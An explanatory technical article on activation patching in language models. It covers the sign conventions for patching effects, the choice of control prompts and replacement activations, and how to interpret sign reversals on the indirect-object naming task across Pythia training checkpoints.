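# Interpreting sign changes in activation patching effects across training

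## What activation patching measures and what the sign means

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt, replaces one piece of its internal state with the corresponding piece from a different run, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

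Most patching studies examine finished models, but some developers also release checkpoints saved during training, and a researcher can run the same patch on each one. Sometimes the patch improves the model's performance on a task early in training but damages it later, so the effect changes sign. The meaning of this change depends on which activations the researcher overwrote, what they replaced them with, and how they scored the result.

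### Inside the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each position in the text, the model passes a vector, called the *residual stream*, through a stack of layers. The stream starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it, so later layers receive the sum of the embeddings and all earlier layers' outputs.

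Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks, which most papers call MLPs, work on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Papers name a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one raw score per vocabulary token, called a *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

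An *activation* is the value of one of these intermediate vectors during a particular run, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer, or the output of one head. Activations vary from prompt to prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for every prompt but differ between *checkpoints*, which are copies of all the weights saved after a given number of training steps.

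Research that compares checkpoints usually uses Pythia, a family of openly released models. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the model at step 1,000 has seen about two billion. The architecture stays fixed throughout training, so a researcher can patch the head in the same position at two checkpoints, but it may not do the same job at both. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that different heads can take over a given job during training, even while the overall procedure persists.

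### The naming task

The test case throughout is indirect object identification, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made standard. The usual example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", because John, who has been named twice, is the one giving the drink.

| Label | Meaning | In the example |
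|---|---|---|
| IO | The name mentioned once (the indirect object), which is the right answer | Mary |
| S1 | The first mention of the repeated name | the first "John" |
| S2 | The second mention of the repeated name | the second "John" |
| END | The last position, where the model answers | "to" |

S without a number stands for the repeated name. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random single-token names so that each name has one score at END. Later experimenters also vary whether IO or S1 comes first, because otherwise a model could succeed by always picking the name in the same position.

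The usual score is the *logit difference*:

LD = logit(IO) − logit(S), with both logits read at END.

LD is positive when the model scores the right name higher than the repeated name, and negative when it scores the repeated name higher. Softmax divides both names' exponentiated scores by the same total, so LD is also the difference between their log-probabilities. An LD of 1 makes the right name about 2.7 times as probable as the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean LD of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and LD was positive on 99.3 percent of them. On a single prompt, an LD of 3.56 would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

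Unlike probability, LD is roughly additive across the parts of a transformer, because each part adds its output to the residual stream (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A component that raises a logit by 2 might raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on where the model started. This makes probability harder to compare across checkpoints, where the starting point changes a lot. However, LD measures only the gap between the two logits, so it rises whether Mary's logit goes up or John's goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each logit separately as well. A large LD also doesn't show that the model was likely to produce either name.

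### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied this task to explain how a fully trained model does it. They traced the answer back from the logits and found a *circuit* of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's parts that performs most of the computation for the task. Its main path has three stages. Duplicate-token heads act at S2, attend back to S1, and write a signal that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads act at END, read that signal from S2, and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to the repeated name. The name-mover heads, also at END, then attend mostly to IO (0.59 of their attention on average) and copy that name into the output.

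The circuit also includes backup name movers, which do little until the regular ones are disabled and then take over the copying. Two *negative* name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, which on this task lowers the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this makes the model's mistakes less confident. So even in a fully trained model, disabling some heads improves LD.

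The same type of head can help in one model and hurt in another. Tigges and colleagues studied copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has appeared in the text and that the model already predicts strongly. In GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance because they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, they helped because both names already had high scores before these heads acted, and the heads lowered the score of the one that occurred more often. Otherwise, the Pythia models appeared to use much the same algorithm as GPT-2 small. Much smaller models can also do the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models specifically for it and found that one with two layers and one head per layer performed comparably to one with several heads.

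The 2022 circuit describes one model at the end of its training. Later researchers can use its names for the roles that heads might play, but it is weak evidence about whether any head played those roles at step 2,000.

### One patch, step by step

Activation patching uses two prompts. The researcher scores the model on the *target prompt* and takes the replacement activation from a run on the *source prompt*. (Heimersheim and Nanda, and several others, call the target the "destination".)

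1. Choose the place to patch, for example the residual stream at S2 after layer 4, or the output of one head at END.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and store the activation from that place.
3. Run the model on the target prompt without interfering, and record LD. This is the native run.
4. Run the model on the target prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen place, overwrite the activation with the stored one and let all later layers compute as usual.
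5. Record LD again, still for the target's two names, and compare it with the native value.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) give a typical case. Their target is the sentence about Mary and John. Their source is a *non-duplicate control*, the same sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John" so that no name repeats. They store the residual stream at Alice's position in a band of early layers and write it over the target's stream at S2. The target's text does not change, so the model can still use "John" at S1. They do not score the source prompt, which has no single right answer.

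This kind of patch can only detect differences between the two prompts. Both sentences are in English, involve a shop, and call for a name at the end, so the swap leaves whatever the S2 activation carries about those things mostly unchanged. Replacing John with Alice changes both whether the name is repeated and which name it is, so the patch can't separate the effects of the two.

### Noising and denoising

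Researchers usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour of interest *clean* and the altered one *corrupted*. *Noising* means putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, as in the S2 patch just described, and *denoising* means putting a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda read noising as a test of whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore it.

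Noising and denoising can identify different components, so a researcher who runs only one of them could miss components that matter. Suppose an output C appears only when components A and B are both active. Noising either one destroys C, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does not restore C, because B is still corrupted. If instead either A or B is enough to produce C, noising A alone has no effect because B still produces C, while denoising A restores C completely.

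The gap also appears in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked every attention head by its effect under each method. For the naming task in GPT-2 medium, with a corruption that removed the repetition, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. The paper describes noising as the current default.

"Clean" describes the prompt, and the model may not answer that prompt correctly at every checkpoint in training. Noising a mature model breaks a behaviour that works, but at an early checkpoint the model may prefer the repeated name on the clean prompt. There is then no correct behaviour for the original activation to be necessary for, so the patching effect can still be measured but is not evidence of necessity.

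### The sign convention

The *patching effect* is the patched score minus the native score:

ΔLD = LD(patched) − LD(native).

Under noising, a positive ΔLD means the original activation was harmful to the right answer, because replacing it helped, and a negative ΔLD means it was helpful. Dahiya and Blondin use this convention, subtracting the original LD from the patched LD, and so does *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), a study of a faster gradient-based approximation to patching.

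Many papers subtract in the opposite order from ΔLD. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the clean score minus the patched score, so a head that helps gets a positive number. They report an effect of −1.25 for the negative name mover L10H7, meaning that patching it raises LD by 1.25, so its ΔLD is +1.25. The sign also depends on the direction of the patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take the patched score minus the unpatched score, as ΔLD does, but they denoise. They insert clean activations, so a positive effect in their tables marks an activation that helps.

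| Paper | Direction | Effect | A helpful clean activation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahiya and Blondin | Noising | patched − native | negative |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Noising | clean − patched | positive |
| Zhang and Nanda | Denoising | patched − corrupted | positive |

Zhang and Nanda also divide the effect by the gap between the clean and the corrupted LD, so that 1 means full recovery. This scale is convenient for a mature model, but across training it can hide a sign change in the effect, because the gap can change sign too. Suppose the corruption swaps which name repeats, and the LD still scores Mary against John. If the mature model has a clean LD of +4 and a corrupted LD of −4, and the patch raises the corrupted run to −2, the raw effect is +2 and the normalised effect is 2/8, or 0.25. If an early checkpoint, which prefers repeated names, has a clean LD of −1 and a corrupted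 LD of +1, and the patch lowers the corrupted run to +0.5, the raw effect is −0.5, but dividing by the gap of −2 gives 0.25 again. The unnormalised difference is therefore safer for comparing checkpoints, because it keeps the sign change.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher noises the S2 activation at two checkpoints of one model, using the same target and source prompts both times.

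| Checkpoint | Run | Logit of Mary (IO) | Logit of John (S) | LD | ΔLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Native | 10.0 | 10.5 | −0.5 | |
| Early | Patched | 10.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 | **+1** |
| Late | Native | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 | |
| Late | Patched | 14.5 | 12.5 | +2.0 | **−1** |

At the early checkpoint, the model gives John a higher logit than Mary when it runs unpatched, and Mary a higher logit than John when the S2 activation comes from the control prompt. The researcher can conclude that at this checkpoint, on these prompts and compared with this replacement, the original activation shifted the model's output toward the wrong name. The improvement from patching came entirely from a drop in John's logit.

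At the late checkpoint, the same overwrite lowers LD by one unit, so the original activation was helping on these prompts, compared with this replacement. It was not indispensable, since Mary is still the more likely answer after patching, with odds of about 7 to 1, down from about 20 to 1. A patch can lower LD without changing its sign, so the sign of ΔLD doesn't show whether the patched model's answer is correct.

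Neither result shows what the S2 activation contained. The +1 could come from a signal that specifically favoured John or from a patch that just disrupted the model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that almost any damage that pushes the two answers' logits closer together will raise LD in a model that favours the wrong answer, and would lower it in a model that favours the right one.

The two results also don't show what training changed. Suppose the vector at S2 is the same at both checkpoints, but later layers raise John's logit in response to it at the first checkpoint and lower it at the second. ΔLD would change from positive to negative. The same sign change would occur if the later layers stayed fixed and the vector at S2 reversed. In 2026, Dahiya and Blondin reported this kind of sign change at S2 in Pythia models, and this report is about how to interpret it.

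## Choosing the control prompt and the replacement activation

A patching effect depends on both the original activation and its replacement, so the same activation can have several effects at the same checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin give an example from Pythia 2.8B at its *floor*, the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy on the naming task. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which LD is positive, so guessing gives 50 percent. The unpatched model scored 29.7 percent. Replacing the outputs of its early feed-forward blocks with outputs from prompts in which no name repeats raised accuracy to 60.3 percent, while using mean outputs raised it to 46.7 percent. Only the first patch raised accuracy above 50 percent, so a researcher who ran just one of them would have reached a different conclusion about whether patching reverses the model's preference depending on which one they chose.

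### The options on one sentence

The target prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with Mary as the right answer. The smallest change is to replace John with Mary at S2, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is also an ordinary example of the task, but the right answer is John. A model that can do the task should use the same procedure on both prompts and reach opposite answers, so patching between them finds components that carry information about which name is the answer. It tends to miss components that only detect that a name has repeated, because a name repeats in both prompts.

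Swapping the name at S2 also moves the correct answer from the first name in the sentence to the second. To keep the answer first, the researcher can exchange the two names throughout: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

The non-duplicate control puts a new name at S2: "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda list this kind of change as a way to trace whether duplicating a name affects the model at all. The sentence can supply an activation, as in the S2 patch, or replace the target prompt altogether. In the second case, which Dahiya and Blondin call an *input edit*, the researcher changes the word itself, runs the model normally, and still scores Mary against John.

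*Resampling* takes the replacement from another prompt, often a randomly drawn one. A common choice for this task is a sentence with three new names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Researchers use the term in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "resample ablation" as another name for noising, whereas *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that generate mathematical formulas, uses "resample patching" to mean an average over several corrupted versions of the input.

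A mean replacement is an activation averaged over a chosen set of prompts, and anything those prompts all share stays in the mean. Dahiya and Blondin average over separate prompts without a repeated name in some experiments and over the prompts being evaluated in others.

Zero replacement, or *zero ablation*, overwrites the activation with zeros, so it needs no second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, includes it for cases where no contrasting pair is available. According to its documentation, patching can produce activations outside the model's normal range, especially with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the mean activation to zeros because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

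To apply Gaussian noise, the researcher adds random numbers to the embedding of "John" at S2, so every layer works from the noised embedding. The noise conventionally has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Random replacement overwrites an activation later in the network. Dahiya and Blondin draw a new random vector for each prompt and layer and scale it to the norm of the activation it replaces.

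| Control | What it removes | What it brings in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap at S2 | John as the repeated name | Mary as the repeated name | Where does the model carry which name is the answer? |
| Non-duplicate control | The repetition, and John at S2 | Alice at S2 | Does this activation's effect depend on the second "John"? |
| Input edit | The same, for the whole model | Alice, from the first layer on | Does the model's preference depend on the second "John"? |
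| Noise on the embedding | Much of the information about which word is at S2 | An input unlike any word | Which clean activations restore the answer? |
| Random replacement | Everything the activation held | A vector with no content from any prompt | Does it matter what this activation holds? |
| Resampling with three new names | Both names and the repetition | Three other names | Which components depend on the names or their pattern? |
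| Mean over prompts | Whatever is particular to this prompt | An average that perhaps no prompt produces | Does the prompt-specific part matter? |
| Zero | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | A value the model may never produce | What does the component contribute in total? |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for finding out what each component tracks. To check a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

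### What the non-duplicate control changes

The non-duplicate control is attractive because it removes the repetition without changing the grammar. If "Alice" and "John" are both single tokens, the control is also the same length as the target, so the two prompts align position by position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, can generate control prompts by swapping one word for another. It checks that the new word is still one token and filters out pairs whose lengths differ.

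In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on the words up to and including its own position. The target and the control are identical until S2, so any difference between their S2 activations comes from that word. Their activations before S2 are equal, so patching from this control at those positions changes nothing. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper that used this control in Pythia 160M, reports an effect of 0.000 at a position other than S2. If that position came before S2, the result confirms that the code works but does not show whether the model uses the position. Random replacement can test positions before S2 because it changes the activations there.

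The control changes the task as well as the repetition and the name at S2. In the Alice sentence, Mary and John have each appeared once, so the sentence gives no reason to prefer either name, and a mature model that suppresses repeated names has none to suppress. Patching from this control can therefore remove a cue, while patching from the name swap replaces it with a cue for the opposite answer.

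The choice of control prompt affects the size of the result. Suppose that the S2 activation in a mature model adds 2 to LD by marking John as repeated, that the activation from the swapped prompt would subtract 2 by marking Mary, and that the activation from the non-duplicate control (the Alice sentence) would mark neither name and leave LD unchanged. ΔLD is then −4 with the swap and −2 with the non-duplicate control, although the original activation is the same. A researcher who changed the control between checkpoints could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

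The swap is especially hard to interpret early in training, because it puts Mary, the right answer, at S2. If an early model simply raises the score of the most recent name, the patch will raise Mary's score, and LD will go up even if the original activation contained nothing specific to repetition. Alice is a better choice because LD doesn't include her logit, but the model can still copy her name.

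### When the patch inserts a competing name

Dahiya and Blondin call the prompt that supplies a head's replacement output a *donor*, and warn that it can carry a particular name into the target. An apparent improvement could then come from inserting a competing name, when the researcher wanted to know what happens if the head's harmful contribution is removed. In a hypothetical case, a head copies John's name to END, and the researcher replaces its output with one from a prompt where it copies Alice's:

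| Run | Mary (IO) | John (S) | Alice | LD | Mary minus her strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 10.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Patched | 10.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

LD rises by 1, but this isn't a repair, because the head is still copying a wrong name. Mary's logit hasn't changed, and Alice now has a higher logit than either name in the sentence.

One remedy is to average over many donors. Dahiya and Blondin's *control-mean replacement* averages a head's output at END over many prompts without a repeated name, then replaces the head's output with that average on every target prompt. The averaged prompts cover several names, several sentence templates and both name orders, so each name contributes little to the average. None of their names or templates appear in the prompts used for scoring. For each model, Dahiya and Blondin built the mean from 64 items and scored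 the patch on 192 others, where an item is a pair of names in both orders. LD rose at all four floors they tested with this method.

They claim only that the replacement doesn't come from one prompt with one competing name, not that every trace of individual names cancels out. Anything the head writes that favours names in general will survive the averaging, but it should have little effect on LD because it raises both names together. The average may also be a vector that the head never produces on any single prompt.

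The other remedy is to change the score. Dahiya and Blondin define a *three-name margin*:

margin₃ = logit(IO) − max{logit(S), logit(ALT)},

where ALT is a third name that does not appear in the target prompt. The margin is positive only if the right name beats both the repeated name and the unrelated one. It can never be larger than LD, since the larger of two rival logits is at least as high as the repeated name's. If Alice is ALT in the example above, the margin falls from −0.5 to −1.0 and exposes the problem.

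It would not do so if ALT were another name whose logit stayed low. The margin protects only against the names the researcher includes in it, so with a single donor, the donor's name is the obvious choice for ALT.

The margin can also rise more than LD. If ALT starts as the strongest rival and a patch lowers only ALT's logit, the margin rises while LD stays the same. Dahiya and Blondin therefore report both and advise against reading them as two estimates of one effect. LD directly tests whether the model prefers the repeated name to the correct one, and the margin checks whether an improvement also holds against another name.

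### Editing the input at the Pythia 160M floor

The input edit avoids the question of whether the patched activation fits the rest of the model, because the model computes everything itself from an ordinary sentence. Dahiya and Blondin ran it on 800 prompts at the Pythia 160M floor, which is step 2,000, replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a third name:

| Measure | Result of the edit |
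|---|---|
| LD | +0.833 (95 percent interval 0.681 to 1.023) |
| Accuracy | from 0.309 to 0.504 |
| Logit of the repeated name | −0.681 |
| Logit of the right name | +0.152 |

About four-fifths of the improvement comes from the fall in the repeated name's logit. A different third name gave a very similar result, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular name. Editing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect, so it's unlikely that just any change to the sentence would have produced the same improvement. The edit also raised LD by an average of 1.076 at the floors of nine other 160M training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

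The accuracy of 0.504 does not mean that the model has started to solve the task, since the edited sentence has no right answer.

The design of the prompts largely determines this result. Dahiya and Blondin balanced them so that each name in a pair takes both roles. In a fully balanced set, our target has a partner that ends "Mary gave a drink to", and putting Alice at S2 turns both into the same sentence. The researcher scores one copy as Mary minus John and the other as John minus Mary, so the two LDs cancel and the average after editing is zero, whatever the model has learned. The LDs cancel exactly only if both partners get the same third name, but the nine additional runs come close. Their LDs after the edit range from −0.343 to +0.392 and average about +0.05.

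The edit's effect on LD is therefore roughly the native LD with its sign reversed, so a sign change in this effect across training shows little beyond a change in the model's answer. The edit's effect on each logit separately is more informative. At the 160M floor, the second "John" mainly raises John's logit and lowers Mary's only slightly.

Like the S2 patch, the edit can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the word itself, because replacing the second "John" also removes one of the places from which the model could copy that name. A model that raised a name's score each time it appeared, without detecting repetition, would also give "John" a lower score after the edit.

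A complementary edit keeps John at S2 and changes S1 instead: "When Mary and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to". This also removes one mention of John, so it can't isolate repetition by itself. Isolating it would require measuring John's logit with his name at both positions, at each one alone, and at neither, and checking whether the effect of having both differs from the sum of the two separate effects.

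### Noise against token replacement

In 2023, researchers had little agreement on how to corrupt a prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with swapping a word for a similar one. On 500 naming prompts in GPT-2 small, they either added noise to the embedding at S2 or replaced the name there with the other name. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

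When effects were scored by the probability of the right answer, token replacement found three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers, while noise found two S-inhibition heads and no name movers. Noise also gave a negative effect to L0H10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps, but token replacement did not. So the choice of corruption can give a component's effect the wrong sign even when the model hasn't changed.

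Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise breaks the model's usual procedure because it gives the layers inputs that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles swapped, but under noise the heads put 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values fully restored LD after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

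The methods also gave different results on factual recall, in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring feed-forward blocks was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda called their evidence for the explanation tentative and did not claim that results from noise were illusory. They recommended token replacement where possible, and noise when no suitable word of the same length exists.

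Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still used noise, especially because it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt. With slightly less noise, the model can still recover the right answer. Training also changes the embeddings, so the usual rule of three standard deviations may add a different amount of noise at each checkpoint. *Explaining the Explainer* uses means and token replacements because noise and zeros take the model outside its normal range.

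Other recent work suggests that a natural source prompt doesn't solve the whole problem. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the control prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three new names. Both controls are ordinary sentences, but the one with new names is further from the target.

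A patch can put the model in an unnatural state even when it is built from natural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, including patching along an average difference between activations. All three produced activations outside the model's normal distribution, although the paper notes that this alone doesn't invalidate the conclusions drawn from them. The S2 patch from the Alice sentence inserts a complete activation that the model produces on an ordinary prompt, but the words after S2 still get "John" from that position in the layers below the patch and "Alice" in the layers above it.

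## Running the same patch at many checkpoints

To test for a sign change, a researcher runs the same patch at several checkpoints. The researcher makes most of the experimental choices before running the first patch, because a choice that depends on the patching results can itself produce a sign change.

### Plot the unpatched behaviour

The first step is to measure accuracy and LD without patching, at as many checkpoints as possible. In the released Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B models, Dahiya and Blondin found that accuracy on the naming task starts near 50 percent, drops, and later rises to nearly 100 percent. The minimum is 31.7 percent for 160M and 29.3 percent for 410M, both at step 2,000, and 36.3 percent for 1B at step 1,000. Mean LD is negative during the dip and positive after it.

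The dip doesn't appear in the language-model loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On a fixed sample of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.96 at step 3,000, 2.80 at step 5,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. So the model got better at predicting text in general while it got worse at choosing between the two names. At the lowest point of the dip, its most likely next token was neither name on 98.7 percent of prompts. The repeated name had an average probability of 2.4 percent, and the correct name 1.2 percent.

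A sparse set of checkpoints can miss the dip. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints with logarithmic spacing, but its example list has none between steps 1,000 and 3,000, where Pythia 160M reaches its lowest point. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studied other behaviours in Pythia 1B on a grid that jumps from step 512 to step 3,000. On the naming task, that grid would have missed the 1B model's lowest point.

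Tigges and colleagues reported that performance in the Pythia models generally does not fall once a model begins to learn a task. This is compatible with the dip, which comes before the model has learned the task. They also wrote that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. They searched for the smallest circuit that reaches 80 percent of the whole model's performance, and it's unclear what that threshold would mean for a model that prefers the wrong answer. A patch at a fixed location avoids this problem because ΔLD has a definite value at every checkpoint.

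### Choose the floor on separate names

The floor is the lowest of many measured accuracies, so it is low partly because of chance errors. This can bias patching results because ΔLD subtracts the native LD. If the native LD is low by chance, ΔLD tends to be high at exactly the checkpoint where the researcher expects a positive effect.

The remedy is to choose the floor on one set of names and confirm it on another. Dahiya and Blondin did this and got the same checkpoint both times. Accuracy at the 160M floor was also low with new sentence templates (30.0 percent) and with both new templates and new names (34.2 percent). It was only 7.5 percent with two-token names, which they scored by the log-probability of the complete name.

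Grouping prompts by how well the unpatched model does on them creates a similar bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a neuroscience example in which researchers find no overall change in firing rate, then split the neurons by baseline activity. The neurons with low baselines now appear to fire faster and the others slower. Similarly, if a researcher splits prompts by native LD, noise alone could make a patch appear to help on the prompts the model got wrong and hurt on the ones it got right.

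### Fix everything else, then patch

Before patching, the researcher also fixes the prompts, the position, the layers, the type of replacement and the score. For the S2 patch, Dahiya and Blondin used the same layers at every checkpoint: 3 to 5 of 12 in the 160M model, 6 to 10 of 24 in the 410M model, and 4 to 8 of 16 in the 1B model. The source prompt has to run through the same checkpoint as the target prompt, since an activation from a different checkpoint would test something else. Numerical precision can matter too. Xu had to run the early Pythia 1B checkpoints in 32-bit arithmetic because some attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers.

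Seemingly minor changes to a method's settings can greatly change which circuit it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of a circuit-finding method: how it combines scores across prompts and the type of replacement. On one task in a Llama model, of all the connections in either the new circuit or the typical one, less than a tenth were in both (a *Jaccard similarity* of 0.086). A researcher who tries several settings at each checkpoint and keeps the clearest result could therefore be comparing different parts of the model.

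The patch should also run at checkpoints where the component looks inactive. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) took heads that attend mostly to the first token in the finished OLMo 1B model and disabled the same heads at training step 1,000. The heads had almost none of that attention pattern yet, but disabling them lowered accuracy far more than disabling comparable heads did.

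### Why nothing may be reselected

If a researcher picks the layers with the most positive effect at step 2,000 and those with the most negative effect at step 143,000, the two results could have opposite signs even if no layer's effect has changed.

Choosing heads again at each checkpoint makes sense when the question is which heads do a given job at that time. Xu screened every head at each checkpoint for induction, a pattern in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In three models, the heads that passed when the pattern first appeared had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33 with those that passed at the end of training. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end, so tracing only the final heads backward would have missed them. But a difference between two such screens combines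 changes within heads with changes in which heads qualify, so a test for a sign change needs a fixed set of heads.

Even in a fixed set of heads, how much each head contributes can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) disabled the same heads of Pythia 14M at every checkpoint. By the last checkpoints, removing one head had nearly the same effect on its layer as removing two. It's worth reporting results for individual heads as well as for the set.

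### What selection does to a head's effect

Fixing the set doesn't remove the bias from choosing it in the first place. A head's measured effect is its true effect plus an error that depends on the particular prompts, and picking the head with the largest measured effect favours heads whose errors were large and positive. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper about AI systems that choose among candidate changes to themselves, gives a formula for how much the winner's measured effect overstates its true one:

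overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected largest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. (A further term averages zero when the prompts used for selection are fresh.)

Pythia 160M has 144 heads, so κ is about 2.6. If the heads' true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, then σ is 0.05 and h² is 0.36. The head that looks most harmful will have a measured ΔLD of about +0.13 but a true ΔLD of about +0.05. If a researcher then measures that head on new prompts at a later checkpoint, they should expect about +0.05 even if the head hasn't changed, so training would seem to have made it less harmful.

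Screening heads only by sign has a similar problem. In an example from the same paper, a candidate has a true effect of −e and the error has a standard deviation of e. Its measured effect is above zero about 16 percent of the time, and is then too high by 1.53e on average. If all 144 heads were like this, about 23 would pass a screen for harmful heads even though all 144 were helpful.

Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another avoids inflating the early effect, because the errors that helped a head get chosen don't carry over to the new prompts. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, lists statistical alternatives, such as shrinking the selected treatment's estimate or computing intervals that account for the selection.

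However, new prompts still run through the same weights. If the heads' true effects drift up and down during training, the most harmful head at step 2,000 is likely to be more harmful then than it usually is, and this will also show up on new prompts because the effect is real. At other checkpoints, the head's effect will tend to be closer to the average head's. In a mature model that does the task well, the average head may well be helpful, so the chosen head's ΔLD could go from positive to negative even if its early and late roles are unrelated.

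One check is to trace randomly chosen heads from the same layers and see whether the selected heads change more. Another is to select the heads at one checkpoint and take the early measurement at a neighbouring one. This is difficult in the released Pythia models, where the floor and the start of recovery can be 1,000 steps apart.

Dahiya and Blondin chose their copying heads at the floor and tested them on separate prompts. The gain from replacing these heads was much smaller at recovery and maturity than at the floor, and it was not consistently positive. They conclude that the heads' harmful contribution is not a fixed property, which may be right, but choosing the heads at the floor would produce some of this decline anyway. They acknowledge the same issue for the suppressing head, which they chose because replacing it did the most damage at maturity, and they call the size of that damage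 "selection-conditioned".

The S2 patch is less prone to this bias because it involves no search over heads and the structure of the task determines the position. With random replacement, the effect of patching stayed positive at S1 and negative at both IO and the token after S1.

### The reversal at S2

The main result comes from the official Pythia 160M model. At each checkpoint, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 with the one from the non-duplicate control:

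| Checkpoint | Native LD | Patched LD | ΔLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (floor) | −0.753 | +0.200 | **+0.953** |
| Step 143,000 (mature) | +3.790 | −0.333 | **−4.123** |

At step 2,000, the floor, the unpatched model prefers the repeated name on average, and the patch reverses that preference. By step 143,000, the unpatched model strongly prefers the right name, and the same patch leaves it with a slight preference for the wrong one. Compared with this replacement, the original S2 activation was therefore harmful at step 2,000 and helpful at step 143,000 on these prompts.

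The earlier workshop paper, *Detection Without Suppression*, reported nearly the same effects, +0.94 and −4.13, but its accuracy figure for the dip was 41 percent, compared with 31.7 percent in the later paper. The depth of the dip therefore appears less stable than the patching effect.

### Other prompts, layers and training runs

The main experiments use a small number of sentence templates, and the model might treat those particular sentences unusually. Dahiya and Blondin therefore wrote 34 sentences by hand with varied syntax and repeated the patch at all three sizes. The brackets give 95 percent intervals:

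| Model | Accuracy at the floor | ΔLD at the floor | ΔLD at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2.9% | +0.882 [0.626, 1.164] | −2.150 [−2.912, −1.391] |
| Pythia 410M | 14.7% | +0.344 [0.165, 0.545] | −3.899 [−4.330, −3.475] |
| Pythia 1B | 14.7% | +0.403 [0.292, 0.528] | −1.565 [−2.254, −0.911] |

This is the best of the robustness checks because it reproduces both the early effect and the later effect of opposite sign. At 160M, the early effect is close to the one from the templates, but the late effect is only about half as large. The sign of the effect therefore seems to generalise better than its size.

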